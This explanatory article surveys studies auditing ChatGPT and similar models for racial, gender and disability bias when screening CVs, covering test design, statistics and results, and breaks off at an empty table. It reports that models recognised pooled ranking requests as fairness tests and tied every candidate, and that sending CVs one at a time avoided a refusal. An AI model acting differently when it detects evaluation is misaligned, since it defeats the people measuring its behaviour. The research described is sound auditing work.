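# Demographic bias when ChatGPT and similar models evaluate job applicants, and the limits of telling them not to discriminate

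## How language models are used to judge applicants, and what counts as bias

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt, the message a user types in. OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on such models. Employers and recruiters use ChatGPT and its competitors to score, rank and summarise job applications. Many countries forbid employers to base hiring decisions on characteristics such as race, sex or disability, which lawyers call protected attributes. An applicant's CV, or résumé, usually contains cues, which are details that reveal or suggest some of these attributes. A first name suggests a gender and often an ethnic origin, and an award from a disability organisation suggests a disability. A proxy is a cue that does not state the attribute but tends to go with it, such as a language, a hobby or a college.

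Researchers test for demographic bias by varying a demographic cue in an application, keeping the qualifications the same, and checking whether the model's assessment changes. The easiest remedy is an anti-bias instruction, a line in the prompt telling the model not to let protected attributes affect its judgement. Such instructions have reduced bias in some experiments but not in others.

### What a recruiter gives the model and gets back

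A screening prompt usually contains an instruction, the job advertisement and the CV. Lippens (2024), in *Computer says 'no'*, told ChatGPT that it was assisting with personnel selection and asked how likely it would be to invite the candidate to an interview. The only answer allowed was a score from 1 (very unlikely) to 100 (very likely). Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told the model that it was a hiring manager and allowed it to answer only "yes" or "no", where "yes" meant a phone screen. A decision to invite an applicant to an interview or phone screen is called a callback.

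Recruiters can also ask for a ranking of several CVs, a summary of each, or an estimate of what the applicant should earn. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models for a salary estimate, a ranked list of ten suitable jobs and a short written rationale for the same applicants. The same cues affected the three outputs differently, so a model can look fair on one and biased on another.

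The form of the model's answer also affects who gets an interview. A score has no effect until the employer picks a cutoff. If the cutoff is 70, losing two points rules out an applicant who would have scored 71 but not one who would have scored 90. In a ranking, an applicant's place depends on the other applicants. A summary leaves the decision to the recruiter, who judges the applicant by what the model included.

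A recruiter can paste CVs into a chat window, where earlier messages remain part of the model's input, so the verdict on the fifth applicant may depend on the first four. Alternatively, software can send each CV as a separate request, without the others, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Lippens sent 34,560 pairings of vacancy and CV this way in about eight hours in June 2023.

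Whether a model sees candidates together or one at a time can affect whether its safeguards are triggered. In the chat window, Lippens gave GPT-3.5, then the free version of ChatGPT, two nearly identical profiles, one Dutch and one Black American. The model listed ethnic background among the few differences, but refused when he told it to evaluate the candidates on that basis. Sending one CV at a time avoided the refusal, because the model had no second candidate to compare. Lippens assumes, plausibly but without offering data, that personnel staff also assess candidates one by one.

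Many employers buy screening software instead of using a chatbot directly. According to Gao and colleagues, virtually all Fortune 500 companies, the largest US firms by revenue, use AI-powered screening software from a single vendor, Workday. This indicates how far automated screening has spread, but it does not measure ChatGPT use, such as when a recruiter pastes CVs into a chat window on her own initiative. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reports over 250 commercial AI tools for personnel work. It describes a typical product as combining parts from different vendors, with a parser that extracts the contents of the CV, a model that ranks applicants and a threshold that filters them. Some of the ranking models only match text and do not generate it, so findings about ChatGPT do not necessarily apply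 to them.

### Pre-training and post-training

Developers build models like those behind ChatGPT in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns from an enormous collection of text to predict the next piece of a text. The resulting pre-trained model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. OpenAI has not published exactly what text it used for ChatGPT's models, but Lippens lists websites, books, manuals, forums and job boards. Some of that text is hostile to minorities, and some job advertisements contain stereotypes about them. The model learns these patterns as it learns to predict the text.

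Post-training turns the pre-trained model into an assistant. People write sample answers or rate the model's own, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. At this stage, a developer can teach the model to refuse requests to judge people by ethnicity. Post-training changes how the model responds, but it does not necessarily erase the associations the model learned in pre-training.

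Post-training may also overcorrect for bias. Gao and colleagues found that a 2023 model favoured applicants with White-sounding names, while later models showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black-sounding names. They suspect that changes in post-training caused the shift, but their evidence is indirect because they compared finished models from different years and companies, not the same model before and after post-training.

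### Unequal treatment and unequal outcomes

Discrimination in employment can mean disparate treatment or disparate impact, and a hiring tool can show either one without the other. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a rule that does not mention the attribute but screens out one group more than another. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) illustrates the difference with two cases that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought in 2019. The agency alleged disparate treatment by a retail chain after employees at two branches told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. It also alleged that a trucking company's physical abilities test had a disparate impact on women.

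The same distinction applies to language models. Matched CVs list the same qualifications and differ only in the cue under test. If a model scores Emily's CV above Lakisha's matched one, it treats them unequally. A model could also give every matched pair identical scores but mark down any gap in employment. The name would then have no effect, but among real applicants women would lose out more often than men if more of them had taken time out to raise children. Matched CVs cannot reveal this second problem, because matching removes the differences in background that cause it.

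US regulators judge hiring outcomes by the four-fifths rule. Sharma and Molamohammadi explain that a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as adverse impact, and the employer must then show that the procedure is necessary for the job. If an employer invites 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.70, which is below the threshold. Disparate treatment has no such threshold, since US law prohibits any reliance on a protected attribute in hiring, however small the effect.

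Economists also offer two explanations for why an employer would treat matched applicants differently. The first, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1950s, is that the employer, its staff or its customers would rather not deal with members of a group, even at some cost. The second is statistical discrimination, in which the employer does not dislike the group but cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and so relies on a belief about the group's average. For example, a manager might pass over young women because he thinks they leave sooner. Even if he is right about the average, he is wrong about the women who would have stayed. Kline and colleagues note that the law generally prohibits both kinds of discrimination, since both treat individuals differently because of a protected attribute.

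Lippens describes ChatGPT's bias as statistical discrimination because its output follows patterns in its training text. The label fits only partly. An employer who discriminates statistically is trying to estimate productivity, but a language model learns from how people write about a group, including abuse on forums as well as anything true about the labour market. The writers' aversion to a group can therefore affect hiring decisions even though the model has no aversion itself.

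### The experiments on human employers

Researchers test language models by copying a method that social scientists developed to test people. In a correspondence experiment, researchers invent applicants, send their matched CVs to real employers and compare the replies. Because the researchers assign the names at random, they can attribute a systematic difference in replies to the names. The callback gap is the difference between two groups' callback rates, in percentage points.

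The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent nearly 5,000 CVs in response to over 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped the names that people matched to the wrong race. For most advertisements they sent four CVs, two stronger and two weaker, and put a Black-sounding name on one of each pair.

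Applicants with White-sounding names needed to send about 10 CVs to get one callback, and applicants with Black-sounding names about 15. White-sounding names thus brought 50% more callbacks, the same advantage as eight additional years of experience.

The experiment also offers evidence about why employers discriminated. Better credentials widened the gap, bringing White applicants nearly 30% more callbacks and Black applicants a smaller gain. If employers had used race only to fill in what a CV left out, a stronger CV should have narrowed the gap. The gap was also about the same across occupations and industries, and Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that existing economic theories explained their findings poorly.

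Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 very large US companies. Each vacancy received up to eight applications, sent in pairs with one White-sounding and one Black-sounding name. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names. The gap was still 2.1 points after controls for other application features, region and timing.

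Gao and colleagues give the gap as 1.6 points rather than 2.1, and describe it as the gap within employers, after adjustment for employer and occupation. The article by Kline and colleagues reports no such estimate, and adjusting for the employer should hardly matter in their design, because nearly every vacancy received equal numbers of applications with Black and White names. Averaged job by job, the gap is 2.0 points. The figures close to 1.6 in the article and its appendix measure other things. One is the gap for a narrow reference group (men under 40 whose CVs had none of the extra features the researchers varied), and another is a firm average from an alternative statistical model. The right figure to compare with a language model's average gap is 2.1 points.

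The gap in the later experiment is about a third smaller than Bertrand and Mullainathan's in percentage points, but less than a fifth as large in relative terms. According to Gao and colleagues, Bertrand and Mullainathan's 50% gap was about 3.2 points on a callback rate of 6.5%. The later gap was 2.1 points, with callback rates of 23.0% for Black applicants and 25.1% for white applicants. This gap is 9% of the Black callback rate, largely because employers contacted many more of the applicants. The ratio of the two rates is about 0.92, so an employer with these rates would clear the four-fifths threshold while still treating matched applicants differently.

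Discrimination varied widely between companies. The racial gap had a standard deviation across firms of 1.9 points, almost as much as the average gap, and the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the callbacks that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero because some firms favoured men and others favoured women, with a standard deviation across firms of 2.7 points. A language model with an average gap near zero could likewise have opposite biases in different jobs.

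Meta-analyses pool the results of many experiments. Kline and colleagues cite one from 2017 in which White applicants in recent US experiments received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants, which means Black applicants received about 26% fewer. Lippens reports a similar figure worldwide. In a 2023 meta-analysis he wrote with two colleagues, applicants from ethnic, racial or national-origin minorities received 29% fewer positive responses than majority applicants. The gap ranged from 8% for Hispanic applicants to 41% for Arab applicants.

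The 2023 analysis covered nearly all correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020, including those on disability. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, employers discriminated against applicants with disabilities at least as severely as against applicants with salient ethnic characteristics. Sharma and Molamohammadi nonetheless describe disability bias in AI hiring tools as underexamined.

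## How a test with matched CVs is built

Researchers call a matched-CV test of a language model an audit. It takes several steps, from choosing the vacancies to comparing the model's answers, and a poor choice at any step can produce a gap between groups when the model has no bias, or hide a bias it does have.

Matched CVs are easier to build for a model than for human employers. A recruiter who receives two identical CVs will notice, so field researchers have to vary the wording and the work history. A model that gets each CV in a separate request has no access to the earlier ones, so Lippens could send 18 copies of the same CV for each vacancy and change only the name.

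### Vacancies and base CVs

The choice of vacancies determines which jobs the result applies to. Lippens took 1,920 advertisements from the Flemish public employment service, covering 23 occupations and three levels of experience. Gao and colleagues drew 6,007 entry-level US postings from a commercial database, with a mix of employers similar to that in the large field experiment by Kline and colleagues. Their prompt gave only the firm, job title, location and date of each posting, so the model had to infer the job's requirements. For *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) used language models to write 700 job descriptions for 70 occupations. This method covers many jobs with little effort, but invented advertisements and CVs may lack the oddities of real ones.

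The base CV should put the applicant near the borderline between acceptance and rejection. If the applicant is so strong that the model always accepts them, a small bias against a name cannot change the decision. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tried to avoid this by writing CVs that met all the mandatory criteria for a job but only 80–90% of the desirable ones. Most of their nine models shortlisted every applicant anyway, which left no difference to measure.

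Matching can also fail by accident. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reran part of their hiring test with reworded instructions, using only some of the combinations of name and application. With one of the new wordings, applicants with White-sounding names averaged 3.43 on a five-point scale and those with Black-sounding names 3.01. The gap arose because the schedule that assigned names to applications had given Black-sounding names to weaker ones, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with White-sounding names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the names on the same applications, the new wording made almost no difference. Researchers who analyse a subset of their data therefore need to check that the names are still balanced across stronger and weaker applications.

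### Choosing the cue

Most audits use names, and researchers usually pick them from population records. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses 320 US first names, 40 for each combination of race and gender. It takes these from lists based on voter registrations and mortgage data, and adds common surnames from the census. Men and women in the same racial group share surnames, so surnames cannot explain a gender gap.

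A test with only a few names cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of those particular names. In Lippens's experiment, GPT-3.5 gave Tanguy Mangala an average of 69.69 out of 100 and Gaetan Bihsinga 62.64, although both names stood for Central African men. That seven-point difference is about three times the largest gap between any group and the Dutch-named applicants. Some of it is probably due to chance. Lippens used 812 combinations of first name and surname, each on an average of about 43 CVs. Scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, so chance alone typically moves an average of 43 scores by about two points. It is therefore not surprising to find two names that differ by seven points among several dozen.

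The remedy is to use more names. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names per group, each on at most 12 CVs. Researchers with fewer names can at least repeat the analysis, leaving out a different name each time. Vohra and Ravikiran had five names for each combination of race and gender, and leaving out any one name changed their main estimates by at most 0.02 standard deviations.

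Using more names does not help if they all carry the same unwanted signal. Names that suggest race often suggest social class as well. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked how people perceived their names and found that the intended race was almost always clear, but that perceived class varied with it. Auditors who find a gap between such names therefore cannot attribute it to race alone. Names can also signal a nationality or a language. In Lippens's Dutch-language test, applicants with White American names scored about one point below those with Dutch names, even though both groups are majorities in their own countries. He reads this as a preference for names that fit the language of the prompt. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes more generally that a name can mix ancestry or class with other cultural cues.

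The result of a test may depend on which cue indicates the applicant's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared how models respond when that cue is a name, a dialect or an explicit label. Changing the kind of cue affected the responses more than changing the group did. A finding about names may therefore not hold when a club or an award on the CV indicates the group.

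Real CVs combine several cues, and some researchers change several at once. Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns together with descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A gap could then come from the words rather than the gender. To separate the two, they took 300 CVs and added the crossed versions, a man's name with the "female" words and a woman's name with the "male" words. With all four versions, they could measure the effect of each change while holding the other constant, and the two effects add up to the original gap.

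### Checking that the model recognises the cue

If a model does not recognise a cue, a finding of no bias means little. Researchers therefore run a manipulation check, in which they ask the model which group an applicant seems to belong to. In Keita and colleagues' check, four models identified the intended group in 98.5–100% of answers about Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. They did so in 48% of answers for Native American versions and 8% for White versions, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparing Black and White applicants in that study is therefore closer to comparing Black applicants with applicants of no stated race.

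Subtle cues are even harder for models to recognise. Chen and Xiao left out names and varied only a short text about the applicant's activities and interests. All their models recognised the most explicit version every time, but recognition of the faintest version ranged from 9% to 69% across models. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check whether their models recognised the names, and they acknowledge that weak recognition could have made their estimates too small.

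Some audits also include a CV without a name. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, replaced the name with "Name Redacted" and compared every named version with this one. This comparison can show whether a model marks one group down or another up. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored an underqualified applicant between 8 and 24 points lower when the CV carried a name, whichever of six groups the name suggested. Comparing only the groups with each other would have partly missed this effect. Webster interprets it as a penalty for having a name, but the design cannot distinguish that from a bonus for CVs marked "Name Redacted".

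### Choosing the prompt and the form of the answer

Researchers have to decide whether to ask the model for a yes or no, a score or a ranking. Scores give less detail than their scale suggests, because models tend to use only a few of the available values. On Lippens's scale from 1 to 100, GPT-3.5 gave a score of 70 in 42% of cases and 50 in 25%. A two-point difference between group averages could therefore mean that one CV in ten fell from 70 to 50 while the other nine kept their scores.

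Because the scores are bunched, the choice of cutoff matters. With a cutoff of 50, GPT-3.5 would have invited 97% of applicants, so hardly any group could have been at a disadvantage. With a cutoff of 80 or more, it would have invited almost nobody. Only the cutoffs in between produced a difference between groups, and an employer who wants to choose among applicants has to use one of them.

Bunching also distorts standardised effect sizes, which divide the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. In Webster's data, the French chatbot Le Chat penalised White men applying for a human resources job by about six points out of 100. Because the model gave nearly the same score every time, the spread was tiny and the effect size came out at 6.9, when researchers usually call 0.8 large. Readers need the difference in points or percentages to judge how serious a bias is.

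### Judging one CV, two CVs or a pool

Judging CVs one at a time is the simplest format. The number of requests grows in proportion to the number of applicants, and no applicant's score depends on who else applied. But a coarse scoring scale can hide a slight preference.

Asking a model to choose between two CVs can reveal a gender preference that scoring them separately may miss. Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which applicant was better qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was a negligible 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model showed a significant difference.

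Comparing CVs directly may reveal a preference that a ten-point scale is too coarse to show, or it may force a model to choose between CVs it would otherwise rate equally. Chen and Xiao's results support the second explanation. They asked nine models to compare CVs containing text that suggested different ethnic backgrounds with a version without that text. With Anglo applicants as the comparison group, forced choices produced a selection ratio of 0.39, less than half the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the disparity disappeared.

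Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, which is right if the question is whether the models consider one group less qualified. But an employer with one interview slot and two equal applicants has to choose between them, and if the model tends to choose against the same group, that group loses interviews. An audit should therefore follow the employer's own prompt on whether to allow ties.

Judging applicants in pairs also takes many more comparisons as the pool grows. As *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) explains, a model may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so a reliable ranking requires comparing every applicant with every other. For 100 applicants, that means 4,950 pairs.

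Ranking a whole pool in one request avoids this problem, but if the CVs are identical except for the names, the model can easily recognize the test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models from 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, sets of four applications that were identical except for names suggesting four different races. When they later asked the models what the request had been for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The models ranked all four applicants equal every time. They also tied every set in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of a hidden preference, but they do make the format useless for measuring bias.

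To get around this, researchers put applications of different quality in the same set. *FAIRE* (2025) builds groups of five CVs, one per race, from different originals, and averages each race's rank over many groups. Vohra and Ravikiran arranged their sets so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position on the list. No single set looked like a test, and only 2% of answers identified one as a test. They made 36 comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage, using these sets as well as ratings and yes-or-no decisions on single applications. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none showed a statistically significant difference by race or gender.

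### Order effects

When a model sees several applicants together, their order affects its choice. In Rozado's experiment, the models chose the applicant listed first 63.5% of the time. Of the 22 models, 21 favoured the first applicant and one favoured the second. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the labels also had an effect, and the models chose Candidate A in 52.3% of cases.

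The remedy is to present each pair twice, so that each group comes first once. In Rozado's test, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the first candidate 63.5% of the time, which implies that they chose the woman about 70% of the time when she came first and about 43% when she came second. Always listing the man first would therefore have made the models appear to favour men, while always listing the woman first would have made their preference for women look three times as large as it was.

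Presenting each pair in both orders cancels the effect of order in the average, but it does not make any single decision reliable. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose the better of two summaries, with each pair shown in both orders. Depending on the model, reversing the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs. The study did not test CVs, but a recruiter who asks a model to compare two candidates only once runs the same kind of risk.

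Longer lists have too many possible orders to test them all. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common alternative: submitting the same candidates several times, in a new random order each time. Researchers can also estimate the effect of position and subtract it. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first gave candidates an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049. The data were too noisy to establish that position mattered more.

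### Random variation between identical requests

A model can give different answers to the same request, partly because the software is usually set to pick each word at random from among the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the software always picks the most likely word. Gao and colleagues used a temperature of zero and describe the resulting decisions as deterministic. Keita and colleagues, like Vohra and Ravikiran, point out that some variation can remain in practice even at zero.

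Researchers therefore need a noise baseline, a measure of how much the answers vary when the request stays the same. Webster submitted every named CV three times, each time in a new chat. Ten of the 13 model versions he tested gave fairly consistent scores, but when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the underqualified CV without a name, the standard deviation was 29.5% of the average score. In 13 of 39 combinations of model and job, scores shifted significantly from one round to the next, so a researcher who tested all the CVs with men's names in one round and all those with women's names in the next could have mistaken the shift for a gender gap.

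Noise has to be measured over as many identical requests as there are groups, so the baseline for six groups is the difference between the highest and lowest scores from six identical requests. Morla and colleagues first measured bias as the difference between the highest and lowest scores among six groups, but measured noise as the difference between only two identical requests. The bias figure was about 2.4 times the noise figure, which they took for a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart, on average, than two random numbers. For normally distributed scores, the ratio is about 2.25 even if the model has no bias, so nearly all of the apparent disparity was an artefact.

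### Calculating the callback gap and testing it

For yes-or-no answers, the main result is the callback gap. Gao and colleagues created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 vacancies (they had dropped one for missing data), which gave 24,024 pairs with one Black-sounding and one White-sounding name. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023 that OpenAI has since retired, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it called back only the White applicant, and in 443 only the Black applicant. The gap is the difference between these two numbers divided by the number of pairs:

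(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of White applicants

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such a gap. It ignores the pairs in which both applicants got the same answer, since they reveal nothing about the effect of the name. If the name made no difference, each of the remaining 1,396 pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would favour each side. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

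χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the White applicant got a callback, and c the number in which only the Black applicant did. Subtracting 1 is a small correction that makes the test slightly more cautious. With GPT-3.5's figures:

χ² = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 = 259,081 / 1,396 ≈ 186

If the name had no effect, χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value of 186 practically rules out chance. Random variation between requests cannot explain it either, because it would add about equally to b and c.

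With this many pairs, even a small bias can produce a high χ². A difference of 75 between b and c, a gap of only 0.31 points, would have been enough to pass the 5% threshold. The gap understates how often the name mattered. The answer differed within 5.8% of pairs, but some of these differences favoured White applicants and others Black applicants, so most of them cancelled out.

### The discrimination ratio

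Researchers also report the discrimination ratio, because the same gap in callback rates matters more when callbacks are rare. The ratio is one group's callback rate divided by the reference group's.

Often the ratio has to come from a statistical model that estimates odds and not rates. The odds are the chance of a callback divided by the chance of none, and the odds ratio (OR) compares the odds of the two groups. If p is the callback rate of the reference group, the discrimination ratio (DR) is:

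DR = OR / ((1 − p) + p × OR)

In Lippens's experiment, a cutoff of 60 would have led to interviews for 74.92% of applicants with Dutch names and 69.20% of those without. The odds of an interview are 2.99 and 2.25, so the odds ratio is 0.75. The formula for converting this to a ratio of rates gives 0.75 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), or about 0.92. Applicants without Dutch names would have been invited about 8% less often, but mistaking the odds ratio for a ratio of rates would put the gap at 25%.

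The gap between two groups' invitation rates can narrow while the ratio worsens. When Lippens raised the cutoff to 75, the rates fell to 18.79% for applicants with Dutch names and 16.00% for the others. The gap narrowed from 5.7 to 2.8 points, but the ratio worsened from 0.92 to 0.85. A stricter employer would have rejected fewer people because of their names, but applicants without Dutch names would have lost a larger share of their chances of an invitation.

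### Allowing for repeated vacancies and many comparisons

McNemar's test treats every pair as independent, but the four pairs for one vacancy share an employer and a job. If a model is biased about a particular job, all four pairs may show it, and counting them separately exaggerates the certainty of the result. Researchers deal with this by treating each vacancy as a cluster. Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 vacancies at random from their list, with repeats allowed, and calculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Clustering made no practical difference here, since treating all the pairs as independent gives the same interval to two decimals.

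A further problem arises when researchers make many comparisons. At the 5% level, one test in 20 will find a difference where none exists. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial bias, and if none of them had been biased, the chance of at least one false alarm would still have been about 50%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 14 tests the threshold becomes 0.36%, and two of their racial gaps no longer passed it. (For the 13 gender tests they give a threshold of 0.5%, but the correct figure is 0.38%.)

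Lippens corrected for multiple comparisons with Holm's method, which applies the strictest threshold to the strongest result and gradually relaxes it for the others. Before the correction, women with Eastern European and Black American names seemed to face an additional penalty for their gender, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. After the correction, the p-values rose to 0.41 and 0.66, so chance could easily explain both results.

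Rozado used the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, as did Vohra and Ravikiran. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of the findings. Webster rejected it for his main analysis because he considered even a limited share of false alarms too risky when claiming discrimination.

### What it means when an audit finds no bias

An audit that finds no bias may have been too small to detect it. To see what their test could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their triage rankings. When they lowered one group by half a position, their analysis estimated the disparity at 0.48 positions. It also detected a disparity of a quarter of a position, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 positions from zero. For hiring, they later collected more rankings, which let them rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 positions for Black applicants.

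A model may also treat all groups alike because it barely distinguishes between applicants. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". In mid-2025 he tested the free versions of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, with three fictitious CVs for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention. xAI's Grok 3 appeared to be the fairest. For the finance and human resources jobs, it gave the same average score to all six combinations of race and gender and to the CV without a name.

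Webster then submitted each CV for the two jobs it did not fit. GPT-4o, the standard model in ChatGPT at the time, gave the human resources manager 83 points for the human resources job, the fraud applicant 61 and the finance manager 24. Grok 3 gave them 92, 92 and 89. Across all three jobs, whether the CV fitted the job explained an estimated 79% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores and none of the variation in Grok 3's.

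In another test, Webster wrote two CVs for service workers with no experience in finance and submitted them for the job of finance director. One was well written. The other was full of absurdly used financial terms, and claimed, for example, that the applicant had overheard conversations about working capital. Grok 3 gave the first CV 15 points and the second 92. Le Chat's reasoning version gave them 10 and 89.5. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both low scores.

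Grok 3 gave a score of 15 to an unsuitable applicant whose CV contained no financial terms, so it had some ability to judge suitability, though a crude one. Webster also used only three jobs and a handful of CVs, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested. His objection still applies to any audit that finds no bias. An employer should check that the same model, with the same prompt, scores suitable applicants higher than unsuitable ones before treating such a result as evidence of fairness.

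## Race and ethnic origin signalled by names

Most researchers who tested GPT-3.5 found that it disadvantaged at least some minority names. Researchers who tested later models more often found no gap, or one in favour of Black-sounding names. Most of the gaps are small, and two tests of the same model sometimes show it favouring different groups.

### GPT-3.5 with Dutch-language CVs

In Lippens's experiment, GPT-3.5 gave applicants with Dutch names an average of 67.6 out of 100, and every other group scored lower:

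| Names | Points below Dutch names |
|---|---|
| Eastern European | 2.42 |
| Asian | 2.16 |
| Black American | 1.84 |
| Turkish | 1.75 |
| Hispanic | 1.63 |
| Central African | 1.55 |
| Arab | 1.41 |
| White American | 0.96 |

All eight differences are statistically significant. Arab applicants faced the largest penalty from human employers, but here they faced the second smallest, after White Americans.

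Lippens attributes the penalty for White American names to the language of the prompt, which should affect White and Black American names about equally. Black American names still scored 0.88 points lower than White American names, a gap he attributes mainly to ethnicity. Scores differed more between individual names than between groups, though this was partly due to chance.

Gender made no significant difference overall, but it did for Turkish names. A Turkish name lowered men's scores by 0.86 points and women's by 2.64, and the difference between the two penalties remained significant after the correction for multiple comparisons.

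Lippens found the gap in jobs that required good language skills and in full-time jobs. Where the advertisement asked for good French, for example, applicants with Dutch names averaged 70.3 and the others 68.1. He reads both results as signs of statistical discrimination, since employers may assume that minority applicants speak the language less well and may reserve better conditions for the majority. The evidence on working hours is weak, because only 60 of the 1,920 vacancies were part-time. Those vacancies had 120 applications with Dutch names in total, so a gap of the usual size in part-time jobs could easily have been missed.

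### GPT-3.5 with American CVs

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented CVs for 20 entry-level jobs in the United States. They drew each applicant's work history, education and skills at random from real-world data, rather than using matched pairs of CVs, and relied on the large sample to even out qualifications between groups.

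Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100, White women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower. Women as a whole averaged 0.45 points more than men. Black applicants as a whole averaged only 0.07 points less than White applicants, which is not significant at the 5% level. A Black-sounding name lowered men's scores by 0.30 points but raised women's by 0.16, so a test that compared only Black with White applicants would have shown almost no difference.

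If an employer accepted applicants who scored 80 or above, about 35% would pass. Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than White men with similar CVs, while White women would be 1.4 points more likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely. The gap lowers Black men's chance of passing by about 4% in relative terms. The pattern hardly changed when An and colleagues added a full job advertisement to the prompt, with or without an equal-opportunity statement.

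They later extended the test to four models released in 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Their summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models favoured women and that most scored Black men below White men, though elsewhere it attributes the penalty for Black men to all five.

### Models that match texts by similarity

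In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) report results from a different kind of model from ChatGPT. White-associated names were favoured in 85.1% of their tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%, with no significant difference in the remaining 6.3%. The University of Washington announced the study in October 2024 in *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names*.

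Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar vectors. Screening software can then compare the vector of a job description, *a*, with the vector of a CV, *b*, by calculating their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software ranks the CVs by this number and forwards those at the top. The name is part of the CV's text, so it moves the CV's vector slightly towards or away from the job description's, which can be enough to change whether the CV is forwarded.

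An embedding model does not write answers as ChatGPT does, so it cannot refuse a request or explain its output, and training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory replies does not affect it. Wilson and Caliskan's result is therefore relevant to hiring software that ranks CVs by similarity, but it does not predict how ChatGPT will rate an applicant.

Their experiment used 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. Each group had 20 first names, all paired with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. For each model and occupation, they selected the 10% of CVs most similar to each job description and checked whether one group was overrepresented, which gave 27 tests for each comparison. Men's names were overrepresented in 14 tests and women's in three. White men's names were overrepresented relative to Black men's in all 27.

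These figures are the percentage of tests that found a preference, and they do not measure the size of the gap. Any statistically significant difference counts as a preference, however few applicants it affects. The race percentages are also puzzling, because neither 8.6% nor 6.3% of 27 tests is a whole number.

Wilson and Caliskan's choice of names is a larger problem, because some of the preference for White names could be a preference for common names. To mirror the US population, they picked White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black names.

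### Fourteen chat models from 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues gave the same yes-or-no test to 14 chat models. The table shows how often each model answered yes and which group's names received more callbacks. They list Claude Haiku 4.5 as released in 2024, but the table uses the correct year, 2025.

| Model | Released | Said yes | Callback gap in points | Significant after Bonferroni correction |
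|---|---|---|---|---|
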